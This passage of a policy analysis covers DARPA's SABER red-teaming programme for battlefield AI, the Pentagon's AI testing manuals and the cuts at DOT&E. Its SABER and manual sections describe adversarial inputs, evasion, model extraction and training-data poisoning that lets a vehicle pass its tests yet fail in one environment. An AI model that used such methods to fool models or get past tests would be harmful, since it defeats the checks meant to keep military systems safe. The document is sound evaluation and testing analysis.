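In December 2026 Bryce Barros, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, argued that the number of demonstrations alone is a poor measure of Pillar II. In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), he proposed measuring demonstrated performance against agreed operational requirements and the time from an agreed military need to initial fielding. He also proposed that the partners start from a shared military problem, ask whether existing or planned equipment, different tactics or better interoperability could solve it, and then direct experiments at whatever gap remained. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* had made a similar complaint in 2025, calling Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem".

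The shared drone models do poorly on both of Barros's measures, judging by what is public. The governments have published no requirement for them, and without an agreed need, the time to fielding has no start date. More than three years after Upavon, the British government was still describing "early iterations" of the toolbox. The P-8 algorithms have got further, and both American and Australian aircraft have used them. That fits Barros's argument, because all three navies already needed to find submarines faster. But the algorithms also had an easier route into use, since they run on a crewed aircraft already in service.

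Officials defend the experiments as the way to get new technology ready. Major General Hugh Meggitt, who heads Australia's defence innovation accelerator, said companies need realistic training environments to test and strengthen their products. Captain Keith Taylor of the Royal Navy said that working with the other two countries "accelerates the readiness" of autonomous systems. At Keen Sword, US Colonel Jeffrey Newcamp also argued for moving ideas quickly from the laboratory into the field.

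A stronger argument for experimenting first, which these officials did not spell out, is that requirements written before anyone has flown a shared swarm are largely guesswork. In 2022, for example, hardly anyone could have said how quickly a team in the field should be able to retrain a model. The partners also cannot learn much from jamming a joint swarm until it works without jamming.

This justifies the Upavon trial better than a fourth year of trials without a published standard. Barros does not want the partners to stop experimenting, so the disagreement is mostly about when they should agree on requirements and how much those should shape the next trial. His measures carry a risk, since a programme can reach the field sooner by skipping the retest after an update. The performance requirement would prevent that only if the partners wrote it strictly enough. For example, it might state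 how often the swarm, running the version of the model that will fly, must identify a given set of vehicles while an opponent jams its links.

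## DARPA's programme to build a red team for battlefield AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to test vehicles against inputs designed to fool their AI models. No government has reported doing this in an AUKUS trial. Sherman (2025), in *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*, reported that DARPA announced the programme on January 29, 2025. Over two years, a red team is to attack the AI in an off-road vehicle and then the AI in a drone, and to get measurably better at it. DARPA has described the design in some detail, including the formula for scoring the attacks, but has not published any results.

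### From the laboratory to the field

*SABER*, DARPA's web page for the programme, traces the problem to 2014, when researchers showed that whoever controls a model's input can manipulate its output. Others later showed that an attacker could corrupt a model's training data, steal the model, or fool it with a physical object. DARPA objects that most of these researchers worked in favourable conditions that no enemy would have.

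DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation that invited companies to bid, describes the practical difficulties of attacking AI on a battlefield. The light and weather change, the vehicle and the object in front of it may both be moving, and the sensor processes the picture before the model receives it. An attack that works on a stored image may not work under these conditions.

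DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on how badly a model can fail, because the attacker in those tests has every advantage. Nobody knows how close a real attacker could come to that bound. The agency also worried that alarming laboratory results might make the military reluctant to adopt AI at all.

The "upper bound" is somewhat too reassuring because it covers only the attacks researchers have tried. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, told DARPA's news service that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine different kinds of attack. A combination might do more harm than any single laboratory attack, so the real risk could be higher or lower than the research suggests.

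Bastian also thinks that earlier work concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he argued that testers have to consider the whole pipeline, from the training data to the vehicle's use of the model. In the solicitation, DARPA gives the example of an attacker who corrupts the training data so that the model does badly in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges, and the vehicle would therefore pass its tests.

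The Pentagon tests systems against ordinary cyber attack in an established series of phases, ending with a red team that plays the adversary. For AI, Bastian (2025) wrote in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders, that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". He wrote that the department lacked procedures, adequate tools, a test ground, and guidelines for certifying such a team. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook for developmental testing does cover adversarial testing, but this testing also requires people who know how to do it.

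DARPA's earlier programme, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), worked on defence. When DARPA (2019) introduced it, existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack. The researchers built a virtual testbed, which DARPA (2021) released to the public. DARPA noted at the time that people often believed a defence would work against many attacks, only to find that it failed against minor variations. DARPA later passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office and requested no money for GARD in fiscal 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

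### The teams and the rules of attack

SABER has three teams. Contractors develop the attack techniques and combine them into one toolkit. Research groups that already work for DARPA or the government bring their vehicles and act as the blue team. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and university-affiliated research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates the results. The contractors and the government team make up the red team.

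DARPA says the score mostly measures how well the government team performs, so that team is scoring its own work. This would be a serious flaw in an acceptance test but matters less in a research programme. Even so, the results would be easier to trust if outsiders scored a few runs.

The red team can use physical objects, adversarial inputs, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, separately or together. An attack counts only if it works through the AI. For example, using a cyber attack to corrupt the model's output so that the vehicle steers wrongly counts, but taking over the steering directly does not.

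The rule makes the results easier to interpret, because if a vehicle stops, the cause is its AI rather than something like a weak password. It also means that SABER cannot measure the total risk to a vehicle. A truck whose model withstands every attack may still be useless once an opponent jams its radio link, the sort of jamming the Australian scientists tested at Cultana.

According to DARPA's solicitation, the red team would get no passwords, no back doors installed beforehand and no copy of the model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answers bidders' questions, qualifies this slightly. The red team will receive general information about each vehicle, and the experiments will include several levels of access. Attackers with "white-box" access can see inside the model, while those with "black-box"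 access can see only its inputs and outputs. DARPA also lists "gray-box" access, which lies between the two, and "hidden-box" access, which presumably means that attackers cannot even query the model.

Varying the red team's access to the model may be the most valuable part of the design. If an attack stops the vehicle only when the red team can see inside the model, keeping the model secret is a real defence and the laboratory results exaggerate the danger. If the attack works about equally well at every level of access, the laboratory results are a fair guide. DARPA also plans to vary how hard the attacks are to detect, which matters because an operator who notices an attack can take over.

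DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the blue team what it found, but the programme pays only for identifying vulnerabilities, so someone else will have to fix the vehicles and test the fixes. TORVICE, by contrast, was meant to "identify and resolve" vulnerabilities, according to the British and American governments.

### The ground vehicle

DARPA did not name the ground vehicle in the solicitation. One bidder assumed in a question that the red team would attack RACER, DARPA's own off-road driving programme, and the agency answered without correcting this. DARPA also told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle, which fits RACER because Overland AI, one of the companies that grew out of the programme, came from a laboratory at the University of Washington.

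RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) began in 2021 and was ending in January 2026. Its main product is a set of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can drive any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, according to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026). The test vehicles ranged from modified off-road buggies to a 12-ton, 20-foot-long machine described in DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). In October 2025, Army engineers used the heavy version in a mine-clearing demonstration. The next month, soldiers playing the enemy in a large exercise in California sent the lighter vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA did not report that anyone attacked the vehicles' AI on either occasion.

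RACER's software drives without GPS or a prebuilt map, so an opponent gains little by jamming or spoofing satellite navigation and has more reason to attack the part of the software that interprets the terrain. SABER's red team plans to attack that part. The Jeep and pickups at Cultana faced attacks on their positioning signals, but a vehicle like RACER is better suited to testing attacks on a model.

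The blue team tries to raise the vehicle's average speed when driving itself, which is its main measure, and the red team tries to lower it. Speed is easy to measure and very important for a vehicle that may come under fire, but it captures only part of what can go wrong. DARPA compares RACER to a driver who keeps going over the crest of a hill because roads rarely end there, but slows down on seeing cones and an awkwardly parked car. An attack that only made the software less certain would slow the vehicle, so the red team would score well even though the vehicle had responded sensibly. An attack that made the software mistake a ditch for flat ground might not slow the vehicle until it reached the ditch.

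DARPA has not said how the testers will score a vehicle that never arrives. Counting its speed as zero would penalise a crash properly, but averaging its speed over the distance it covered would not.

Retraining complicates testing for DARPA, as it does for the AUKUS partners. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, said that engineers can now retrain a model for new terrain in a day, when it used to take weeks. An attack that worked in one experiment may therefore fail in the next because the model has changed. SABER's exercises will also include a working system for retraining, so that the red team can try to corrupt the data. One bidder asked whether the blue team would be sure to train on the corrupted data. DARPA promised only to test such cases, with "no guarantees", which is realistic because an enemy would have no guarantee either.

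### The drone

The second exercise uses small rotary-wing drones, whose AI is supposed to finish a mission after an opponent has cut the link to the human pilot. The British Army argued for AI-powered swarms on the same grounds when it described the jamming in Ukraine. But autonomy also makes the drone more dependent on a model that the opponent can attack, and SABER will test that weakness.

The blue team is measured by the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that the drones complete, and the red team by the share that fail. DARPA told bidders to assume that the drones fly independently, not as a swarm. People will supervise the systems and be able to intervene, a role engineers call "on the loop". The agency said that the red team's effectiveness would depend on the supervisors' decisions as well as the machine's. An attack that fools the model but not the supervisor might therefore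 have little effect.

DARPA deliberately chose two very different systems. The drone moves freely in three dimensions and will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras. The ground vehicle is confined to the terrain and will probably also carry laser rangefinders, radar and GPS. Bastian reasons that methods which work on both should also work on new battlefield systems. They would be worth trying, but two systems are a small sample, and success against both would be weak evidence that the methods would work on, for example, a boat that navigates mainly by radar. SABER also covers only models that interpret data, such as those that classify objects in a picture, and not generative AI.

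### How the score works

Both exercises use the same score, which Bastian calls R. In the solicitation it has the name ARTE, for AI red team effectiveness:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour without attack and 15 under attack, P is 0.75. T is the time the red team needs to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. DARPA converts both to a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c express how much each factor matters and add up to 1.

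The part in brackets is a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1. As the attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper, it gets smaller and R gets larger. The lowest possible R is 1, for an attack that does no harm and takes the maximum time and money.

Time and cost are worth including, though laboratory researchers can often ignore them. An attack that takes six months to prepare and slows one truck is hardly a threat. One that a soldier can set up in ten minutes is a threat even if it does less damage, because the enemy can use it widely.

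But adding the three factors lets one make up for another. The table shows four cases with invented numbers and a weight of one third for each factor.

| Invented case | P | T | C | R | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.18 | |
| Faster and cheaper attack | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 1.41 | +20% |
| More damaging attack | 0.325 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.41 | +20% |
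| No attack at all | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | +155% |

In the baseline, the three numbers add up to 2.55 and average 0.85, so R is 1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.18. To raise R by 20 per cent, the red team has to bring the sum down to 2.125. It can do this through time and cost alone, by cutting T plus C from 1.8 to 1.375, while the vehicle still drives at 75 per cent of its normal speed, as in the baseline. Or it can leave time and cost unchanged and slow the vehicle to about a third of its normal speed. R is the same in both cases, although a commander would want to know which had happened.

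The last row shows the extreme case, in which doing nothing takes no time or money and scores 3 with equal weights. An attack that stopped the vehicle completely, with T and C still at 0.9, would score only 1.67. DARPA would presumably not accept "no attack" as an entry. In his slides, Bastian sketches a "feasibility boundary" around the acceptable combinations, which may be meant to exclude attacks that do no harm, but he gives no values for it. A simple remedy would be to require a minimum amount of damage before time and cost count.

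R also depends on choices that DARPA has yet to disclose, including the maximum against which it scales time and cost. If an attack takes nine days, T is 0.9 when the maximum is ten days and 0.45 when it is twenty. DARPA planned to settle the method after the first experiment in each exercise. That is understandable, since nobody knew beforehand how long such attacks would take, but it lets the people running the programme see the first results before fixing the scale. The weights may also change between exercises, in which case a score of 1.4 against the ground vehicle would not mean the same as 1.4 against the drone.

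The slides appear to contain a slip in the measure for drones. Bastian defines P in words as performance under attack divided by performance without it, but in the table beside the definition he divides the drones' failure rate by their success rate. If drones complete 80 per cent of their missions when left alone and 40 per cent under attack, P is 40/80, or 0.5, by the definition in words. By the table, it is 60/80, or 0.75, because 60 per cent of missions fail under attack.

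The difference grows as the attacks get better. If every mission fails, P should be 0, but the version in the table gives 100/80, or 1.25. R would then fall when the red team had done as well as possible. DARPA's solicitation, published the same day, uses Bastian's definition of P in words and adds that P lies between zero and one. The testers probably use that version.

Bastian also offers 1/R as a rough measure of operational security risk, where a lower value means higher risk. In the table above, 1/R falls from 0.85 to about 0.71 when the attack becomes faster and cheaper.

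Even read correctly, the score measures only the risk from this particular red team. If the team does badly, the vehicle may be robust or the attackers may not have been good enough, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations. A high score is more informative if P itself is low, because the team has then shown that it can stop the vehicle.

### What a 40 per cent rise would show

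Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, and the result is the baseline. DARPA wants R to exceed the baseline by 10 per cent in month three, 20 per cent in month six and 40 per cent in month nine.

These targets are for the attackers. The published design sets no level of performance that a vehicle must maintain under attack, so SABER is an experiment rather than an acceptance test. If the attackers meet their targets, the vehicles' results will be worse in month nine than in month one.

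The 40 per cent target may be harder to meet than it sounds. With the invented baseline from the table and no change in time or cost, the red team would have to slow the vehicle to about 2 per cent of its normal speed. Most teams would look for a quicker or cheaper attack instead. It would be unfortunate if the formula led them to focus on saving money just as they were learning how to do more damage.

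Bastian's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest techniques in all four kinds of attack can assess AI systems more effectively than a team without them. Comparing month nine with month one is a fairly weak test of this, because by month nine the red team has both new tools and most of a year's experience with the same vehicle. That experience would probably improve its attacks even with the old tools. DARPA could separate the two effects by bringing in a second team in month nine that knows the vehicle equally well but has only the old tools, though the published plan does not include one.

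Other things may also change between the experiments. Bastian's slides have the ground vehicle driving in increasingly difficult terrain. Because P is a ratio, harder terrain need not distort the score, as long as the testers also measure the vehicle on the same ground without an attack. Changes in the red team's access to the model are a bigger problem. If the team can see inside the model in month nine but could not in month one, R may well rise for that reason alone.

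DARPA has not said how many runs the red team will carry out. If the team managed 60 in a week and divided them evenly among four levels of access and four kinds of attack, each combination would get fewer than four runs, and chance could easily produce or hide a 10 per cent rise. The team would do better to concentrate its runs on a few combinations.

The programme is still worthwhile whatever happens to R, because a red team that has spent two years attacking real vehicles outdoors will know a great deal that nobody knew in 2025. The most useful findings will probably be specific, such as which laboratory attacks stop working in sunlight or how much harder an attack becomes without a copy of the model.

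### Contracts, schedule and results

DARPA had hoped to start the programme in early November 2025, but the first known contracts began on February 1, 2026. BAE Systems received one worth about $3.9 million, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a republished government notice. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts. HigherGov's entry for the BAE contract, *HR001126CE030* (2026), lists 51 bids.

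In March, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) noted that more contracts might follow. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced another, a two-year contract worth $4 million to develop physical attacks, write evaluation software and take part in the field tests. The three contracts come to about $12.6 million. DARPA planned to choose one contractor to combine everyone's techniques into the toolkit, but none of these sources names it.

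The toolkit is meant to stay in use after the programme ends. Bastian's slides describe an end state in which a software agent takes in information about an AI system and recommends techniques for the red team to use against it. This should help the team keep up with new attacks, which would be hard if it chose techniques by hand.

DARPA set aside four months for preparation, then nine for the ground vehicle, nine for the drone and two for writing up. If the schedule started in February 2026, the first three ground experiments were due in June, August and November 2026, and the fourth is due in February 2027. The drone exercise would then run from March to November 2027. It would take place near West Point in New York if DARPA has kept to the locations it gave bidders. These dates are estimates, and Kitware's later announcement may mean the programme is running later than this.

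As of December 2026, no SABER results are public. DARPA has not released a baseline score or the number of runs, and has not said publicly whether the first experiment took place.

Results may stay secret even after the programme ends. Everyone who takes part in the exercises needs a security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. The agency has reason to be careful, because a toolkit that finds weaknesses in American vehicles could presumably find them in other countries' vehicles too. When a bidder asked whether the programme's scope included ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that it certainly did.

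In March 2025, DARPA told bidders that it intended to hand SABER's products to DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, as well as to U.S. Cyber Command and an Army office that handles simulation and training. Two months later, Hegseth ordered the cuts to DOT&E's staff. The remaining staff have reported gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, one of the four kinds of attack that SABER's toolkit is meant to combine.

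## The Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational testing of AI

DOT&E, one of the offices due to receive SABER's products, already has written rules for testing AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and took effect on December 9, 2024. The armed services and the rest of the department must follow it, including in their secret programmes, however they buy a system. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what the department requires and guidebooks explain how to do it.

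The manual standardises the testing procedure, starting with the data, but each programme sets its own pass marks. The manual applies to everything from small drones to missile defence, so it could hardly state how accurate every model must be or how many attacks every vehicle must survive.

### Four kinds of dataset

The Department of Defense requires each programme to plan for four datasets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
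|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Checking the model's progress and adjusting its settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measuring the model once training is complete | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measuring how the model copes with realistic, partly unfamiliar conditions | Testers only |

Testers may not use the training data to judge operational performance, because the model has already learned from it. Validation data come from the same population as the training data, for example other pictures from the same drives. Developers use them to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns. The test dataset may come from that population too, and developers and testers share it so that both evaluate the model the same way.

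Sharing has a drawback, even if the developers are honest. Suppose they build 20 versions of a model, each of which would recognise 90 per cent of vehicles in the long run, and try them all on the same 400 test pictures. Chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will probably score about 93 per cent, and the developers will choose that one. The extra three points are luck and will disappear on new pictures. The effect grows with the number of versions and shrinks when they share mistakes, as real versions tend to.

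The independent test dataset guards against this. It must not share any examples with the other three datasets, and the developers cannot see it. The programme manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain it.

The Department of Defense requires the independent dataset to include unfamiliar ("out-of-distribution") cases as well as familiar ones. It must also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. Even if testers kept their pictures secret, a model could score well on them and still fail in snow if they came from the same summer drives as the training data. A vehicle in service will meet conditions that nobody photographed in advance, and an opponent has good reason to create more of them.

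The ban on sharing examples between training and test data does not exclude near-duplicates. Two consecutive frames from one video are different examples, but a model trained on the first will handle the second easily. Testers can catch this by measuring how much the test data differ from the training data. The manual lists this measure as one possible way to judge whether a test was adequate, but does not require it.

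The manual is also inconsistent about sharing test data. One paragraph has developers and testers share the "test datasets", while another requires testers to "withhold and reserve the test datasets" for independent testing. The second presumably refers only to the datasets meant for independent testing, but a contractor could quote the first to argue for access to them.

The Department wants the independent dataset to grow over time so that it covers more of the conditions a system will face. Another reason to keep adding data is that whenever testers explain a failure to the developers in enough detail to fix it, they reveal something about the hidden examples involved, which makes those examples less useful for the next test.

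### The model alone and the model in the vehicle

The manual calls for testing a model by itself with metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and a programme needs more than one of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures show a tank, and the model reports a tank in 60 pictures, correctly in 40 of them. Its accuracy, the share of all pictures it gets right, is 97 per cent, but a model that never reported a tank would still score 95 per cent. Its precision, the share of its tank reports that are right, is 67 per cent, and its recall, the share of real tanks it finds, is 80 per cent.

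The testers must then examine the model inside the complete system, including its other components and users. Engineers often compress a model to fit a vehicle's small computer, and the compressed version may behave differently from the one that did well in the laboratory. A vehicle may also carry several models, so the testers must consider each one and their combined effect. They must also assess what happens when the system makes a mistake, and whether users can predict its behaviour, notice when something is wrong and react in time.

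The test strategy must include simulation for conditions that are rare or too dangerous to stage. The department favours a mix of real equipment, people operating simulated equipment, and fully simulated forces. This lets testers explore failures safely, provided they have checked that the simulated vehicle behaves like the real one.

The Department requires a list of checks for the complete system ("must include") but makes the list for the model alone optional ("may include"). The optional list contains an evaluation of the model under adversarial attack. Putting the complete system first is reasonable, since soldiers will use the vehicle and not the bare model. But a weakness that appears once in 5,000 pictures could easily go unnoticed during a few dozen drives, and an inexpensive test of the model alone might have found it.

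### What the testers may see

The programme manager must give the testers access to the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. The programme's test team must also have access to the developers' relevant datasets and trained models. When the department draws up a contract, the test organisations are supposed to help secure access to the validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, the training methods, and the developer's own computing environment. This access should be detailed enough for them to check the developer's reported performance.

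This is far more than DARPA planned to give the SABER red team, whose role was to imitate an enemy. A test organisation needs more because it has to establish whether the evidence is sound. For example, it cannot confirm that the independent dataset is free of training examples unless it can see the training data.

In practice, this access depends on the contract. If the department buys a finished product from a company that never agreed to hand over its training data, testers can use the manual to demand the data from the programme manager, but they have no obvious way to make the company provide it. The department may also have to pay for the rights. Test organisations therefore need to be involved before the department signs the contract, because access may be expensive or unavailable later.

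### The attacks that live-fire testing must include

For AI, live-fire testing must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". The Department of Defense defines all but the first of these in the manual's glossary:

- Data poisoning is the manipulation of data used to train, validate or test a model, with the aim of producing undesirable outcomes.
- Interrogation is questioning an AI system to obtain information, insights or responses.
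- Evasion is a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system so that it gives inaccurate results or fails to do its job.
- Extraction is the use of AI techniques to retrieve specific information or features from data.

The adversarial inputs that SABER's red team is preparing are evasion attacks. Poisoning is worth testing for separately because it can affect the test as well as the model. If an opponent has tampered with the test data, a bad model may get a good score.

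The glossary's definition of extraction seems to be a mistake, because it describes an ordinary data science task, such as pulling dates out of documents, rather than an attack. In AI security, extraction usually means stealing a model, or the information inside it, by studying its responses. A test team that followed the glossary literally could satisfy the requirement without testing for theft. The definition of interrogation has a similar problem because it would cover any user who asks a system a question. Experienced testers will know what the department meant, but a contractor could dispute it.

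The manual's clearest requirement concerning an opponent is that live-fire testing include adversarial attacks, which are optional when testers examine the model alone. Testers must also consider how an opponent could attack the system through its data, its model and its sensors. Jamming and spoofing fall under the general rules for all weapons, so a complete test of an autonomous truck has to combine those rules with the requirements for AI. Neither the manual nor its glossary specifies how strong any attack should be.

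### Retesting after a change

The manual extends testing past a system's entry into service. The programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new operational or live-fire tests. The test strategy must identify which measurements testers will need to repeat as the system and the threat change, for example through new sensors, data or data feeds. It must also include a plan to watch for changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing.

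Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train or retrain the models, including during test events, and identify the regression tests this requires. A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The plans must also track versions of the data and the model, and explain how any change in performance relates to earlier tests. The AUKUS partners retrained models during their drone trials without publishing how they checked the new versions. An American programme under this manual would have to describe those checks in writing beforehand.

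The criteria for repeating a test could still be lenient. The manual does not specify how large a change must be before testers have to repeat a test, and the programme manager, who is also responsible for delivering the system on time, writes the criteria. A manager could decide that only a new sensor triggers a field test and that weekly retraining needs only an automated check. For some systems this would be sensible. DOT&E can object to bad criteria, but only if the programme is on its oversight list.

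A model can also get worse when nobody changes it. One cause is data drift, in which the inputs a system receives become less like those it was trained on, as when winter comes or the enemy repaints its vehicles. Testers must "enable timely detection of data drift", usually by comparing incoming data with the training data. That comparison should detect snow quite well, but it is less likely to detect a single adversarial input, which hardly changes the average of thousands of pictures.

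Testers must also support measures to control a system in the field. The Department's examples are automatic alerts, automatic shutdown, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps if the latest update caused the problem. If the enemy has changed its vehicles, the earlier version will probably do no better and may do worse, because it was trained on older data. In that case, a safer mode in which the vehicle slows down or signals an operator for help would be more useful, if the radio link works.

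### What the manual does not cover

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, because the Department of Defense considers this the most mature area for testing. It excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", but the department promises to update it once procedures for them mature.

The four datasets may explain why. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward for good results, so it has no fixed set of labelled examples to divide into four. Its actions also affect what it encounters next, so a tester cannot simply show it 1,000 stored situations and count the right answers. Generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code, is hard to test for a different reason. Two good summaries of the same report may have almost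 no sentences in common, and accuracy, precision and recall do not measure which is better.

In an autonomous vehicle, the exclusion mostly affects models that make decisions. A model that recognises tanks or ditches has usually learned from labelled pictures, so the manual covers it. The manual excludes models that learned by trial and error how to steer through a forest, evade a missile or divide targets among a swarm. It also excludes language models that turn an officer's spoken order into a plan for several drones. A vehicle may well contain both covered and excluded models. The manual tells testers to consider the combined outcome of all a system's models, but doesn't explain what to do when it covers only some of them.

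Such a system still needs an operational test under the department's general instruction. The exclusion removes the specific requirements for a hidden dataset, access to training methods, written criteria for retesting and tests using the four attacks. A careful programme could adopt these requirements voluntarily, and most of them would work with some adaptation. For example, testers could withhold a set of simulated battlefields from the developers of a reinforcement-learning system, much as they would withhold pictures.

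The boundary is not entirely clear either. Test plans must account for "hallucinations", a fault of generative AI that the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. The word may have been included in preparation for the update, or it may be left over from an earlier draft.

Leaving these methods out was defensible in December 2024, since detailed rules for something nobody yet knew how to test could have produced paperwork and false confidence. But the department has started using the technology without waiting for the rules. Sealevel's *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI*, a blog post by a hardware supplier, describes a 2026 strategy that gives all the department's staff access to generative models such as Gemini and Grok and calls for the rapid development of AI agents. These are mainly tools for office work, not vehicles, but the manual's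 definition of an AI-enabled system includes any software that uses AI, so it would cover them if not for the exclusion.

The promised update had not appeared by July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed Manual 5000.101 with its original date and no changes.

### The 2026 manual on cyber testing

A newer manual partly fills the gap. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.103), issued by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, took effect on February 25, 2026. It applies to all the department's systems, including research prototypes. It does not exclude any kind of AI, so a drone that learned to fly by trial and error must also go through cyber testing.

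The manual lists AI among the places where an attacker might get in. It says planners should consider poisoned training data and model parameters, "altered analytics", and model extraction, here clearly meant as an attack. Each programme's cyber working group should include AI experts where appropriate. However, "consider" is a weak instruction, and the rest of the manual is mostly about conventional cyber attack. An object that fools a camera involves no break-in, so a cyber team would probably not regard it as its responsibility.

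The general rules in Manual 5000.103 are stricter than those for AI. A test team that knows a component will fail may not leave it out of a test or change the plan for that reason. The team must measure normal performance before it attacks the system, which would have answered one of the open questions about the Cultana trial. Before the final review that precedes operational testing, it must also verify that repairs work and do not create new weaknesses. Triggers for reassessment include recurring software releases, new components, changes to the mission, and new methods of attack. A retrained model would presumably count as a software release, though the Department of War does not mention retraining.

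The department also requires testers to assess what happens when an attacker exploits several weaknesses at once, which SABER's manager said nobody had fully explored. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) notes that these requirements increase the need for qualified staff, tools and test facilities. Developmental cyber testing does not replace operational or live-fire testing, so DOT&E's work is still needed.

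### The cuts at DOT&E

DOT&E must approve any departure from Manual 5000.101 by a programme on its oversight list. On May 27, 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

Accounts of its previous size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. CBS News gave 118 civilians, and GAO's audit listed 126 authorised civilian posts. Some of these figures include vacancies and others probably do not. GAO's breakdown of authorised civilian posts by unit adds up to 89 before the order, so it may leave some out.

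| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber unit has regained most of its posts. The land unit, which presumably oversees uncrewed trucks, has regained one of the 15 it lost.

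Hegseth wrote in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The argument has merit, because the armed services run most of the tests themselves and a second office's review of their plans takes time, which matters when drones and the means of stopping them change within months. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing critical independent oversight.

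Critics in Congress objected that the department had not shown its reasoning. Senator Jack Reed called the order "reckless and damaging", Military Times reported. In October 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called it "dangerous" and said there was no evidence of a proper assessment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). In an August 2026 letter published by Warren's office, lawmakers wrote that the department had still provided no justification as of May, and asked who had calculated the savings.

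The order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that manages the department's raw test data. GAO found that this disrupted access to test data for about two months and that the office lost some of the secure rooms it needs for classified work. Contractors had historically filled gaps in the staff's expertise, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. Testing AI depends heavily on such expertise. An official who has spent a career on armoured vehicles may not notice that an independent dataset is too similar to the training data, or that the criteria for retesting are too lenient.

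The cuts to DOT&E did not reduce the manual's requirements, which also apply to programmes the office no longer oversees. For those programmes, the armed services largely check themselves. No published evidence shows that the cuts have led anyone to skip a test of an AI system.

Amy Henninger became director on March 23, 2026, according to DOT&E. In her opening statement to the Senate in July 2025, she said she had recently set up a research effort on adversarial AI, and she promised to press for speed and automation. Manual 5000.101 already requires as much automation as possible. Automation should help with regression tests, which a computer can repeat after every update, but it will help less with deciding which unfamiliar cases belong in a hidden dataset.

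In June 2026, DOT&E was analysing whether its staff matched its workload. Section 904 of the 2026 defence act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and the lawmakers argued in August that the department was not meeting that requirement.

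## The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook for testing autonomous systems

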